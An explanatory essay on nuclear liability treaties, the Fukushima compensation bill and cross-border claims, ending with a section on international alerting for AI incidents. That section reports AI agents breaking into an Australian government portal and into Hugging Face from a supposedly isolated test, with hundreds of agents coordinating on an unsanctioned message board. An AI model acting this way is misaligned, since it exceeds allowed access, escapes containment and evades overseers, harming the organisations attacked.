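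The rule protects operators and insurers from being sued in whichever country has the law most generous to victims. The World Nuclear Association adds that victims benefit too, because the court is close to the damage and they need not travel far. This is true for the French victims in our example, but the Swiss farmer has to sue in a foreign court, perhaps in a language he does not speak, and under French law wherever the convention leaves a point open. Foreign victims, for whom an international treaty was needed, are therefore the people the rule disadvantages most.

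Three other rules reduce that burden. The court may not treat victims differently because of their nationality or where they live. Its final judgment is enforceable in every other party without a new trial, so an operator cannot avoid paying by keeping its money in one of them. The Swiss government may also bring the case on its farmers' behalf, if they agree. A state that is sued cannot claim immunity from the court's jurisdiction, but it can still claim immunity from having its property seized.

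The revised Paris Convention requires its parties to treat victims equally only for the first €700 million of compensation. Above that amount, a party may attach its own conditions to extra compensation. The parties made a non-binding recommendation on how to apply reciprocity to these extra funds. Countries that have also joined the Brussels Supplementary Convention must follow stricter rules for the money up to €1.5 billion.

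The revised Paris Convention also covers damage in any non-party state that has no nuclear installation, on the reasoning that such a state creates no nuclear risk. Ireland, which is not a party, seems to qualify. A non-party that has nuclear installations qualifies only if it has joined the Vienna Convention and a treaty linking the two conventions, or if its own law gives equivalent benefits on the same principles.

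### Why a war removes the operator's liability

Both conventions free the operator from liability if the accident is directly due to armed conflict, civil war or insurrection. The Paris parties justify this in their commentary by calling such events "the responsibility of the State as a whole". But the conventions don't make the state pay in the operator's place. If shelling caused a radioactive release at the Zaporizhzhia plant, victims abroad would have no claim against the operator under the Vienna Convention, to which both Ukraine and Russia are parties. They would have to claim against a state, with all the difficulties that involved after Chernobyl in 1986.

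The war exclusion does not cover terrorism, whatever the scale of the attack, so the operator remains liable under the Paris Convention. Germany reserved the right to hold operators liable even for accidents in Germany that result from war. Under the revised Paris text, operators are also liable for accidents caused by earthquakes or floods. Older versions of the convention allowed an exemption for a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character, and the Supplementary Compensation Convention of 1997 still allows it for states that rely on the model rules in its annex, unless the installation state's own law provides otherwise.

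### The treaties from 1960 to 2022

Western European governments made the Paris Convention for themselves, while the Vienna Convention was meant for the whole world. According to a 1963 IAEA report, the Vienna Convention took the agency more than four years to prepare and came out of a conference of sixty nations. Its preamble refers to "some minimum standards", and the minimum for liability was a modest $5 million per accident. The treaty defines the dollar by its 1963 gold value of $35 an ounce, so a court that applied the definition literally would arrive at a far larger sum today.

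The table shows how the amounts have grown. Some are in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, each worth about $1.40 in April 2026. The membership figures are from the World Nuclear Association for the same month.

| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Amount for one accident | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention | 1960 | 1968 | Operator: standard maximum of 15 million units of account (SDRs since the 1982 protocol), minimum 5 million | 16 |
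| Brussels Supplementary Convention | 1963 | 1974 | Operator and states together: 120 million units of account, later SDR 300 million | 13, all in the Paris Convention |
| Vienna Convention | 1963 | 1977 | Operator: at least $5 million at the 1963 gold value | Mainly outside western Europe |
| Joint Protocol | 1988 | 1992 | None of its own | Members of either the Paris or the Vienna Convention |
| Protocol to the Vienna Convention | 1997 | 2003 | At least SDR 300 million | 17 |
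| Supplementary Compensation Convention | 1997 | 2015 | SDR 300 million from the installation state, plus an international fund | 12 |
| Protocol to the Paris Convention | 2004 | 2022 | Operator: at least €700 million | 16 |
| Protocol to the Brussels Supplementary Convention | 2004 | 2022 | Operator and states together: €1.5 billion | 13 |

When the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986, victims in a country that belonged to only one of the two conventions could not claim under the other. Even if the Soviet Union had belonged to the Vienna Convention, Swedish farmers could not have used it, because Sweden belonged only to the Paris Convention. States closed this gap in 1988 with the Joint Protocol. If an accident happens in a Protocol member that belongs to the Paris Convention, victims in a Protocol member that belongs to the Vienna Convention can claim as if their own country had joined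 the Paris Convention, and vice versa. The convention of the country where the accident happened governs the claims, so courts don't have to reconcile two sets of rules.

The Joint Protocol links the Paris and Vienna systems but does not make their compensation equal. Germany and the Czech Republic have both joined it, so Czech victims of a German accident would share in at least €700 million. German victims of a Czech accident would have a treaty right to only the 1963 Vienna minimum, because the Czech Republic has not joined the 1997 protocol. A country's own law may require its operators to pay more. Britain has signed the Joint Protocol but not ratified it.

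The Vienna system is also divided internally. Most of its members never accepted the 1997 protocol, which sets a minimum of SDR 300 million, and many are still under the original text. A state that accepts the protocol is normally still bound by the old text in its dealings with states that have not, according to the IAEA's *Protocol to Amend the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*. The Paris members avoided such a split by ratifying together, but this took almost eighteen years. The 2004 protocol offered newcomers a lower minimum of €350 million for five years, but this option expired in 2009, long before the protocol took effect on 1 January 2022.

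The higher limits raised the amount operators had to insure. In its *Universal Registration Document 2021*, the French power company EDF, which owns nuclear plants in Britain, expected the limit for British operators to rise from £140 million to €700 million and then, over five years, to €1.2 billion.

### Three layers of money under the Paris and Brussels conventions

Countries in both the revised Paris and Brussels conventions guarantee €1.5 billion for each accident. The operator's insurance pays the first €700 million. The state where the installation is located then pays up to €500 million, bringing the total to €1.2 billion. All the Brussels members, including that state, jointly pay the last €300 million. A state may make its operators liable for more of the total, as Britain plans to do by setting their limit at €1.2 billion. Victims bring one claim regardless of who pays.

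If an accident in France caused €1.4 billion of damage in Brussels member countries, the operator's insurance would pay €700 million, the French state €500 million and the Brussels members together the remaining €200 million. If the damage were €2 billion, the three sources would pay their maximum of €1.5 billion, leaving €500 million of losses uncompensated. A court that reduced all claims equally would then award 75 cents for every euro lost, but national law may instead give priority to claims for death and injury.

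The members divide the shared layer by a formula, with 35 per cent of it depending on the size of their economies and 65 per cent on the thermal power of their reactors, meaning the heat they are licensed to produce. Imagine a member with 10 per cent of the group's combined gross domestic product and 20 per cent of its reactor power. Its share is

0.35 × 10% + 0.65 × 20% = 3.5% + 13% = 16.5%.

It would pay €33 million of the €200 million in the example, or €49.5 million if the accident used up the whole layer. A member with the same share of the economy but no reactors would pay 3.5 per cent, or €7 million of the €200 million. Countries without nuclear power thus contribute to the cost of their neighbours' accidents, but much less than countries that have it. When a new state joins, the shared layer grows in proportion, so the change does not reduce the protection victims already have.

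The two upper layers cover only damage in the territory of Brussels convention members and certain losses at sea. The World Nuclear Association writes that the total of €1.5 billion applies in all 16 Paris states, but its list shows that Greece, Portugal and Turkey have not joined the Brussels convention. After an accident in France, a victim in Greece would be entitled to a share of the first €700 million but would have no treaty claim to the rest.

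### How much a state pays into the worldwide fund

The Supplementary Compensation Convention was an attempt to create a single system covering all the others. A state can join if it belongs to the Paris or Vienna Convention, or if its national law meets the standards in the annex. A state with nuclear power plants must also have joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which means it must accept peer review to take part in the fund. The treaty could not enter into force until five states with a combined 400,000 megawatts of reactor thermal capacity had ratified it, and Japan's ratification in early 2015 took the total past that figure.

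The annex to the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998) contains an exception that fits the United States. It lets a country keep a law that does not channel legal liability to the operator if that law was in place on 1 January 1995. The law must also provide strict liability for accidents with substantial damage outside the site, cover anyone other than the operator who is legally liable, and guarantee at least SDR 1 billion for a nuclear power plant. The Price-Anderson Act meets all of these conditions. Without the exception, the United States would have had to rewrite its own law to join, even though it invented the bargain.

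The installation state must first ensure that SDR 300 million, about $420 million, is available. If the damage exceeds that amount, the members pay into a fund, which is empty until an accident requires it. Each member owes SDR 300 for every megawatt of its reactors' thermal power. Together, the members also owe a further 10 per cent of the total, divided according to their rates of contribution to the United Nations budget.

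A reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so one that supplies 1,000 megawatts to the grid has a thermal power of about 3,000 megawatts. It therefore adds SDR 900,000, or about $1.3 million, to its country's bill. For a whole country, suppose that:

- the members' reactors have a combined thermal power of 500,000 megawatts;
- one member has 60,000 of these, or twenty large reactors;
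- this member's United Nations rate is 4 per cent, and the rates of all members add up to 50 per cent.

The members pay 500,000 × 300 = SDR 150 million for their reactors. The addition of 10 per cent is SDR 15 million, which brings the fund to SDR 165 million. The country in the example owes 60,000 × 300 = SDR 18 million for its reactors and 4/50 of the addition, or SDR 1.2 million, for a total of SDR 19.2 million, about $27 million.

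About 91 per cent of the money comes from payments for reactors, consistent with the IAEA's statement that nuclear power states provide more than 90 per cent. All members share the remainder except states without reactors that pay the minimum United Nations rate, which owe nothing. States with reactors therefore also owe most of the remainder if they have large economies.

The ceiling on what a state must pay for an accident in another country is its United Nations rate plus eight percentage points, applied to the total that the formula produces. In the example, the ceiling is 12 per cent of SDR 165 million, or SDR 19.8 million, and the country's contribution is just below it. With 80,000 megawatts and the same total, the country would owe SDR 25.2 million under the formula but pay only SDR 19.8 million, and the treaty does not require anyone to make up the difference. The ceiling rises once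 the members' reactors reach a combined 625,000 megawatts. It matters most to the United States, which has by far the largest reactor fleet among the members. Below that threshold, the United States, with a United Nations rate of 22 per cent, would pay at most 30 per cent of the total for an accident abroad.

### Half the fund for victims abroad

The treaty opens half of the fund to claims from both inside and outside the installation state. It reserves the other half for damage outside that state, to the extent that the first half has not already paid for it.

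In the example, each half is SDR 82.5 million. Suppose that, after the first SDR 300 million has been spent, victims at home have unpaid claims of SDR 200 million and victims in other member states have SDR 60 million. If the court divides the open half in proportion to these claims, victims at home receive about SDR 63.5 million and those abroad about SDR 19 million. The reserved half then pays the remaining SDR 41 million owed abroad. Victims abroad therefore recover the full SDR 60 million, while victims at home recover less than a third of their SDR 200 million, even though about SDR 41.5 million of the reserved half is unused.

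This result is unusual because the installation state contributes to the fund and its own courts administer the payments. It gives countries without reactors a reason to join, since they pay little and their people have priority for half the money. The installation state can remove that priority by guaranteeing, before any accident, at least SDR 600 million at the national level, twice the basic amount, without discrimination among victims. The whole fund is then open on equal terms to all victims in member states, including the installation state's own citizens.

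The preference for victims abroad does not help people whose country has not joined, because the fund covers only damage in member states and certain losses at sea. The twelve states that had ratified by April 2026 were Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, only Canada and the United States share a land border. If a Romanian reactor contaminated farms in Bulgaria, the Bulgarian farmers could claim under the Vienna Convention, but they could not claim from the half of the fund set aside for victims abroad.

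## How much of a large nuclear accident would the liability conventions cover?

No large nuclear accident has yet tested the liability conventions. The Soviet Union belonged to none of them at the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and neither did Japan when the Fukushima plant failed in March 2011. Fukushima still allows a rough estimate of what they would cover, because Japanese law follows much the same principles and the plant's owner, TEPCO, publishes what it pays. The most generous treaty would have covered only 2 to 3 per cent of the compensation so far.

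### What TEPCO has paid, and who really paid it

Under Japanese law, the operator alone is liable, without proof of fault and without any limit. The government can release the operator from liability if the damage results from "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". It did not do so in 2011, although the tsunami had killed about 19,500 people.

TEPCO had paid about ¥11.74 trillion in compensation by 31 July 2026, according to its progress report on Fukushima, *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026). That is about $74 billion at the April rate of ¥158.98 to the dollar given in Japan IR's *Regarding Fund Disbursement from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). Decontamination accounts for ¥3.77 trillion, almost a third of the total. Businesses that could not ship their products, or lost customers who feared contamination, received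 ¥2.16 trillion. Another ¥1.51 trillion was for lost property value and ¥1.34 trillion for mental distress. The World Nuclear Association writes that evacuees had received over ¥11 trillion by late 2025, but TEPCO's figures show only about ¥4 trillion going to individuals, whether or not they were evacuated.

The size of the bill also took years to emerge. In October 2011, TEPCO expected to owe about ¥1 trillion. Its estimate rose to ¥4.9 trillion by the end of 2013 and ¥13.76 trillion by March 2026. Any government that sets a liability limit before an accident has to guess the total, and even TEPCO's estimate from after the accident was too low by a factor of nearly fourteen.

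TEPCO's liability was unlimited, but it did not have the money to cover it. The law required it to hold only ¥120 billion in insurance or other security, about 1 per cent of what it has since paid. It also had an indemnity contract with the state, which covers risks such as earthquakes that private insurers exclude. TEPCO (2026) reported in August that it had received ¥188.9 billion under this contract and ¥11.55 trillion in grants from a state-backed body, so the grants made up more than 98 per cent of the total. The government created this body after the accident and funds it with special bonds, and Japan's nuclear power companies also pay contributions. TEPCO is supposed to repay the money, but Japan's Board of Audit warned in 2022 that this could take up to 42 years.

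An institution created after the accident therefore paid Japan's victims. A rich state with a strong political reason to help could create such an institution within months. The treaties do not oblige a state to do the same for foreigners once the guaranteed money has run out.

### The treaty amounts as a share of the Fukushima bill

The table shows each guaranteed amount as a share of the $74 billion that TEPCO had paid. It uses exchange rates of $1.40 per Special Drawing Right and an assumed $1.15 per euro. The American figure comes from the Congressional Research Service (2025), which adds $500 million of insurance at the damaged plant to a levy of $158 million on each of 95 reactors.

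| Arrangement | Amount for one accident | In dollars | Share of Fukushima payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, original minimum at face value | $5 million | $5 million | 0.007% |
| Paris Convention, original standard maximum | SDR 15 million | $21 million | 0.03% |
| Vienna Convention, 1997 minimum | SDR 300 million | $420 million | 0.6% |
| Supplementary Compensation Convention, with a fund of SDR 165 million as in the earlier example | SDR 465 million | $651 million | 0.9% |
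| Paris Convention, revised minimum | €700 million | $805 million | 1.1% |
| Paris and Brussels conventions, revised | €1.5 billion | $1.7 billion | 2.3% |
| United States, Price-Anderson Act | $15.5 billion | $15.5 billion | 21% |

Other assumptions would change the percentages but not the conclusion. Without decontamination costs, the bill falls to about $50 billion, and the revised Paris and Brussels money would cover 3.4 per cent of it. At the early 2012 exchange rate, when the yen was worth about twice as much, every share in the table would be roughly half as large.

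The World Nuclear Association objects that Japan made the accident far more expensive than necessary by keeping people out of areas where they would have received only low doses of radiation. This may be partly right, since governments decide how long an evacuation lasts and the operator has to pay for it, but a neighbouring government could be just as cautious with its own people. Even if half the payments had been unnecessary, the best treaty would have covered less than 5 per cent of the rest.

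The conventions would cover smaller accidents much better. In 1999, an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction at a fuel plant in Tokai-mura, Japan, led to ¥14.5 billion in compensation, about $91 million at the 2026 exchange rate. Insurance covered only ¥1 billion, and the parent company paid the rest. American insurers paid roughly $71 million in connection with litigation over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the containment held nearly all the radioactivity. Either total would fit easily within the 1997 Vienna minimum.

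Some states require more of operators than the revised treaties do. Germany makes operators liable without limit and requires €2.5 billion in security for each plant, but even that would have covered less than 4 per cent of the Fukushima bill.

### How people outside Japan fared

Most of the fallout blew out over the Pacific, and no foreign government appears to have made a formal claim against Japan. The best-known foreign claimants were American sailors from the aircraft carrier USS Ronald Reagan, which brought aid after the tsunami. They blamed radiation from the plant for cancers and other illnesses. They sued TEPCO in California in 2012 and later sued General Electric, which had designed the reactors.

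TEPCO argued that the sailors' case belonged in Japan, but a US federal appeals court at first allowed it to continue in *Cooper v. Tokyo Electric Power* (9th Cir. 2017). Japan and the United States had by then both joined the Supplementary Compensation Convention, which sends all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The judges held that this rule did not cover accidents before the treaty took effect on 15 April 2015. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the US State Department wanted to keep the rule as a "bargaining chip" to persuade other countries to join.

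The trial judge dismissed the case anyway, in what she called a "close call", according to Courthouse News. The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with her in *Cooper v. Tokyo Electric Power Co* (2020). Californian law would have let the sailors sue the maker of a defective reactor, but Japanese law lets victims sue only the operator. The judges applied Japanese law because they decided that setting it aside would harm Japan's interests more than setting aside Californian law would harm California's. This permanently ended the claim against General Electric. They dismissed the claim against TEPCO out of comity, or respect for another country's legal system, and left the sailors free to sue in Japan.

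Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rings Eight Bells and Ends Navy Sailor Fukushima Suit* (2021) reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2021. The litigation had lasted more than eight years, and no American court had examined whether radiation had made anyone ill. If the convention had been in force in 2011, the sailors would have had to sue in Japan from the start, which would at least have saved them those years. The convention's fund covers certain losses at sea, so it might also have helped to pay any claims they could prove.

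The most visible cross-border losses in recent years fell on Japanese businesses. After Japan decided in August 2023 to go ahead with releasing treated water from the plant into the sea, some foreign governments stopped importing Japanese products. TEPCO had paid about ¥91 billion in compensation over the release by late May 2026, and most of the claims concerned these import bans, according to its *ALPS処理水放出に関する賠償の取り組み状況* (2026). TEPCO compensated Japanese businesses for losses caused by the bans whether or not the water was dangerous.

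### Reactors and victims outside the treaties

By the World Nuclear Association's count, the Paris Convention covered about 92 operating reactors in April 2026 and the Vienna Convention covered 78. Together, these are roughly two-fifths of the world's reactors, which number somewhat more than 400. Most of the others are in the United States, Japan, Canada and India, which have joined only the Supplementary Compensation Convention.

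China, South Korea, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran belong to none of these treaties. They run roughly 90 reactors, most of them in China, so more than a fifth of the world's reactors are outside the system. A Japanese or Vietnamese victim of a Chinese accident would depend on Chinese law, which in 2015 limited the operator's liability to 300 million yuan and provided for up to 800 million more from the state. The two sums came to about €160 million for all victims, in China and abroad.

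Two countries can also belong to different treaties and have none in common. The United States has joined only the Supplementary Compensation Convention and Mexico only the Vienna Convention, so neither country's citizens would have a treaty claim for an accident in the other. Russia belongs to the Vienna Convention but has not ratified the Joint Protocol, which links the Vienna and Paris Conventions. Swedish and German victims of a Russian accident would therefore have no treaty to rely on, much as after Chernobyl in 1986. Finland dealt with this gap in 2014 through a separate agreement with Russia.

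Ukraine, where Chernobyl is, and Sweden have both joined the Joint Protocol, so a Swedish reindeer herder could now claim against a Ukrainian operator for a peacetime accident. But Ukraine caps its operators' liability at SDR 150 million, about $210 million, and victims in all countries would have to share that amount. The Swedish government alone paid about that much in compensation after Chernobyl, in today's money.

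### A worked example on the French border

The French nuclear power plant at Cattenom is close to both Germany and Luxembourg. Germany has joined the revised Paris and Brussels conventions, but Luxembourg has joined neither. Suppose an accident at the plant causes €6 billion of damage in France, €3 billion in Germany and €1 billion in Luxembourg, and the French court reduces all claims by the same proportion.

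The operator pays the first €700 million. Luxembourg has no reactors, so the revised Paris Convention entitles its victims to a share. With €10 billion of claims, this money covers 7 cents of every euro lost, giving €420 million to French victims, €210 million to German victims and €70 million to victims in Luxembourg.

The next €800 million comes from the French state and the Brussels members together, and only victims in Brussels member countries may claim it. French victims still have €5.58 billion of unpaid losses and German victims €2.79 billion, so the court divides the money two to one, giving French victims €533 million and German victims €267 million.

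| Victims in | Loss | First €700 million | Next €800 million | Total received | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €6 billion | €420 million | €533 million | €953 million | 16% |
| Germany | €3 billion | €210 million | €267 million | €477 million | 16% |
| Luxembourg | €1 billion | €70 million | none | €70 million | 7% |

However, Luxembourg has never agreed under these treaties to leave such cases to the French courts. Victims there could try to sue at home, perhaps even against the company that built the reactor, as the sailors did in California. They would then face the problem of collecting any damages in another country.

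### Is a liability limit a subsidy?

Critics say that liability limits are a subsidy and that they make power companies less careful. The economist Anthony Heyes argued both points in the American policy magazine Regulation in 2002. He compared a power company to a driver whose insurance bill the government pays, and who benefits every year whether or not he crashes.

Economists have found it much harder to say how large the benefit is. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) calculated it from the price of the first $160 million of insurance cover and the American regulator's estimate of how likely the worst accident was. They used these to fit a curve for the probability of losses of every size, including those above the legal limit. They valued the subsidy at $60 million a year for each reactor before 1982, when the limit was $560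 million.

In a comment on the earlier paper, also titled *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that its estimate was based on a misreading of the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Correcting this would reduce the subsidy to between $6 million and $15 million. Heyes later rejected both estimates as unreliable because the method assumes that insurers know the true probability of a disaster and set their prices accordingly. He did not believe that anyone in an insurance company knew that probability.

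In 2008, the US Congressional Budget Office used engineering studies instead, combining the estimated probabilities of fatal accidents at a plant in Virginia with a model of the damage from a release near Philadelphia. Its *Results and Implications of the Analysis* puts the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The office acknowledged that its estimate was imprecise, but noted that even a tenfold error would add only about 1 per cent to the cost. Its figure differs from the 1990 one partly because the limit was about $10 billion by 2008. But the method depends on engineers having thought of every way an accident can happen, and three years later a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima.

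According to the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, insurers have suggested that they could provide another $10 billion to $15 billion of cover for 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time generates about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the extra cover would cost it roughly $8 million to $16 million a year. This is well above the congressional estimate, as expected, because insurers want a profit and a margin for uncertainty. A subsidy of this size would matter to a power company but would do little to determine whether nuclear power is worth having.

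Geoffrey Rothwell, co-author of the 1990 paper, later took a different view of the American law, arguing that there had been no direct subsidy and that victims were better off with the law than without it. The pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights quotes him with approval in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*. Liability is also limited in practice for a company in any other dangerous business, because it buys what insurance it can and goes bankrupt if the damage exceeds its assets. This is a good reason to prefer the American arrangement, which makes every reactor owner pay after an accident, to ordinary law. It is a weaker defence of a treaty minimum of SDR 300 million, because many power companies could pay more than that from their own resources.

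### Liability, regulation and the behaviour of operators

Defenders answer the second complaint by saying that regulators keep reactors safe, whatever the operator might owe after an accident. An operator also stands to lose its plant and its reputation. Heyes accepted that regulation could in principle replace liability, but he was sceptical of regulators, who cannot watch every decision. In a Canadian court case over a similar limit in the 1990s, the economist Ralph Winter said an internal memo from the power company Ontario Hydro showed that it had discretion over safety even under regulation, and that it considered cost when making those decisions. But when pressed, he could not say how much more likely the limit made an accident.

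Fukushima is weak evidence for either side. TEPCO faced unlimited liability and still put off most of its earthquake checks until 2016, so the threat of financial ruin did not make it careful. A critic could answer that the threat was not credible, because a company required to hold only ¥120 billion in security might expect the state to rescue it, as the state eventually did. But Japan's regulator had also allowed the delay. One accident is not enough to show how much either liability or regulation contributes to safety, and better evidence is hard to find because large accidents are so rare.

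### Could insurers cover more?

No insurer will sign a policy for an unlimited sum, and some evidence suggests that even moderate sums are hard to insure. Japan's insurance pool refused to renew TEPCO's cover after the Fukushima accident, so the company had to deposit ¥120 billion with a government office. Germany requires €2.5 billion in security, but insurance covers only €256 million of it. Switzerland changed its law in 2015 because it could not get the cover it wanted from the international reinsurance pool.

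Yet insurers already take on larger nuclear risks when they cover the owner's property. An American plant can get up to $2.75 billion of cover for damage on its own site, while insurers provide $500 million for harm to its neighbours. Damage to a plant is easier to insure because the loss cannot exceed the plant's value plus the cost of cleaning it up. The offer of another $10 billion to $15 billion also came with conditions, including a narrower definition of damage and no thirty-year period for injury claims.

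The American levy on reactor owners bypasses insurers, but it raises the money slowly. Owners pay in annual instalments of $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor takes more than six years. The levy also relies on contributions from about 95 reactors. A country with two or three reactors could raise a comparable sum only by pooling with its neighbours, and the Brussels members have agreed to pool only €300 million.

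### Is a small, certain payment better than a lawsuit?

The remaining argument for the treaties is that victims are better off with a modest sum they are sure to get than with a larger one they have to fight for. Japan's experience supports part of this. A mediation centre had received 32,426 claims against TEPCO by the end of July 2026 and closed all but 740. Four-fifths of the closed cases ended in a full settlement, for a total of about ¥367 billion. Few of these claimants would have succeeded if they'd had to prove that TEPCO was negligent.

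Court cases have been slower, even though strict liability means that plaintiffs do not need to show negligence. On 2 September 2026, more than fifteen years after the accident, a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay a total of about ¥90 million to 103 evacuees, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). That is about $5,500 each. Another 118 plaintiffs received nothing, and the court held that the state was not responsible.

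Japanese victims could claim compensation easily, and their government kept adding money to pay them. The treaties promise foreign victims an easy claim but not the additional money. According to TEPCO's *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026), the company has promised not to reject late claims merely because the legal time limit has passed, whereas the revised Paris Convention still normally ends claims for property damage after ten years. A treaty claim would be worth far more than the sailors' lawsuit after a small accident. After an accident on the scale of Fukushima, however, a farmer across the border would win his case easily but collect only a few cents for every euro he had lost.

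## Could states be bound to warn each other of AI incidents?

Since the liability treaties would leave most losses from a large accident unpaid, a timely warning may help a neighbouring country more than a right to compensation. States could make the nuclear duty to warn cover AI incidents with fairly small changes to its wording. But a government can only warn others about incidents it knows of, and in 2026 the American developer OpenAI twice took days or weeks to find out that its agents had got into other organisations' computers.

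### Slow discovery and slow reporting

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal.

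OpenAI discovered the incident sometime in August, so 44 to 74 of the 84 days passed before discovery, and the remaining 10 to 40 passed before it told Canberra. A law requiring it to report within a day of discovery would have cut the second delay to a day at most but not shortened the first, so Canberra still could not have heard before August.

The second case began during a test of agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have been isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,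 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

So for several days the victim knew of an attack but not its source, while the company responsible had not yet linked its own agents to it. Both companies are based in the United States. If the victim had been a Chinese company or a foreign ministry, its government would have spent those days wondering whether American intelligence was behind the intrusion.

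### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. On 20 September, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). President Trump and President Xi approved a channel in Washington later that week.

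ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are very short. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used almost the same words but kept "AI". Both governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The passages on the channel do not define an incident, name a contact person or oblige either side to send an alert.

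In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he thinks each side should be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models. The developer's country would then send the warning, much as the nuclear convention requires the state responsible for the reactor to do. But EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

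The threshold may be the hardest point to agree on. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a late-September commentary in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, described the channel as still a concept. The two governments had not agreed on who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, or whether each may set its own threshold. China was insisting on reciprocity so that the United States could not define the terms alone.

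Trump and Xi made little visible progress when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi called in general terms for coordination on AI security risks. The report does not mention the channel. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). As of December, neither government appears to have published a threshold, a list of contacts or a procedure for answering alerts.

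Even an unfinished channel is better than the situation in 1986, when a Swedish diplomat had to telephone one Soviet agency after another. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that the channel set a precedent other countries might follow. But it is awkwardly tied to trade. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can negotiate a channel, but they are the wrong people to answer an overnight alert about an AI agent in a power company's network. A trade dispute could also interrupt the talks, although the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China.

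The channel would not have helped Australia, which is not part of it. The Paris Call of 9 November includes a pledge on early warning, but a pledge is weaker than a treaty duty. It resembles the nuclear-weapon states' 1986 promises to voluntarily report accidents that the Early Notification Convention does not cover.

In an open letter in October, scientists proposed a registry of AI incidents. A registry would help developers and regulators learn from past failures, though this is slower than alerting a victim. Besides its alert system for nuclear accidents, the IAEA runs a database with the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency in which regulators share the lessons of events at power plants. An AI registry could also show governments which kinds of failure are common, and so help them agree on a threshold for alerts.

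### What developers must tell their own governments

A government bound to warn others would need a law that makes companies report incidents to it. The European Union has one, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

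An accompanying code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A developer that signs it must send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

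California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a reporting limit of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

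| Rule | Who reports to whom | When the time starts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developer to the EU's AI Office | When the developer learns that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| California | Developer to the state's emergency office | On discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York, from 2027 | Developer to the state | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
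| Early Notification Convention | State to the IAEA and affected states | When the accident happens | "Forthwith" |

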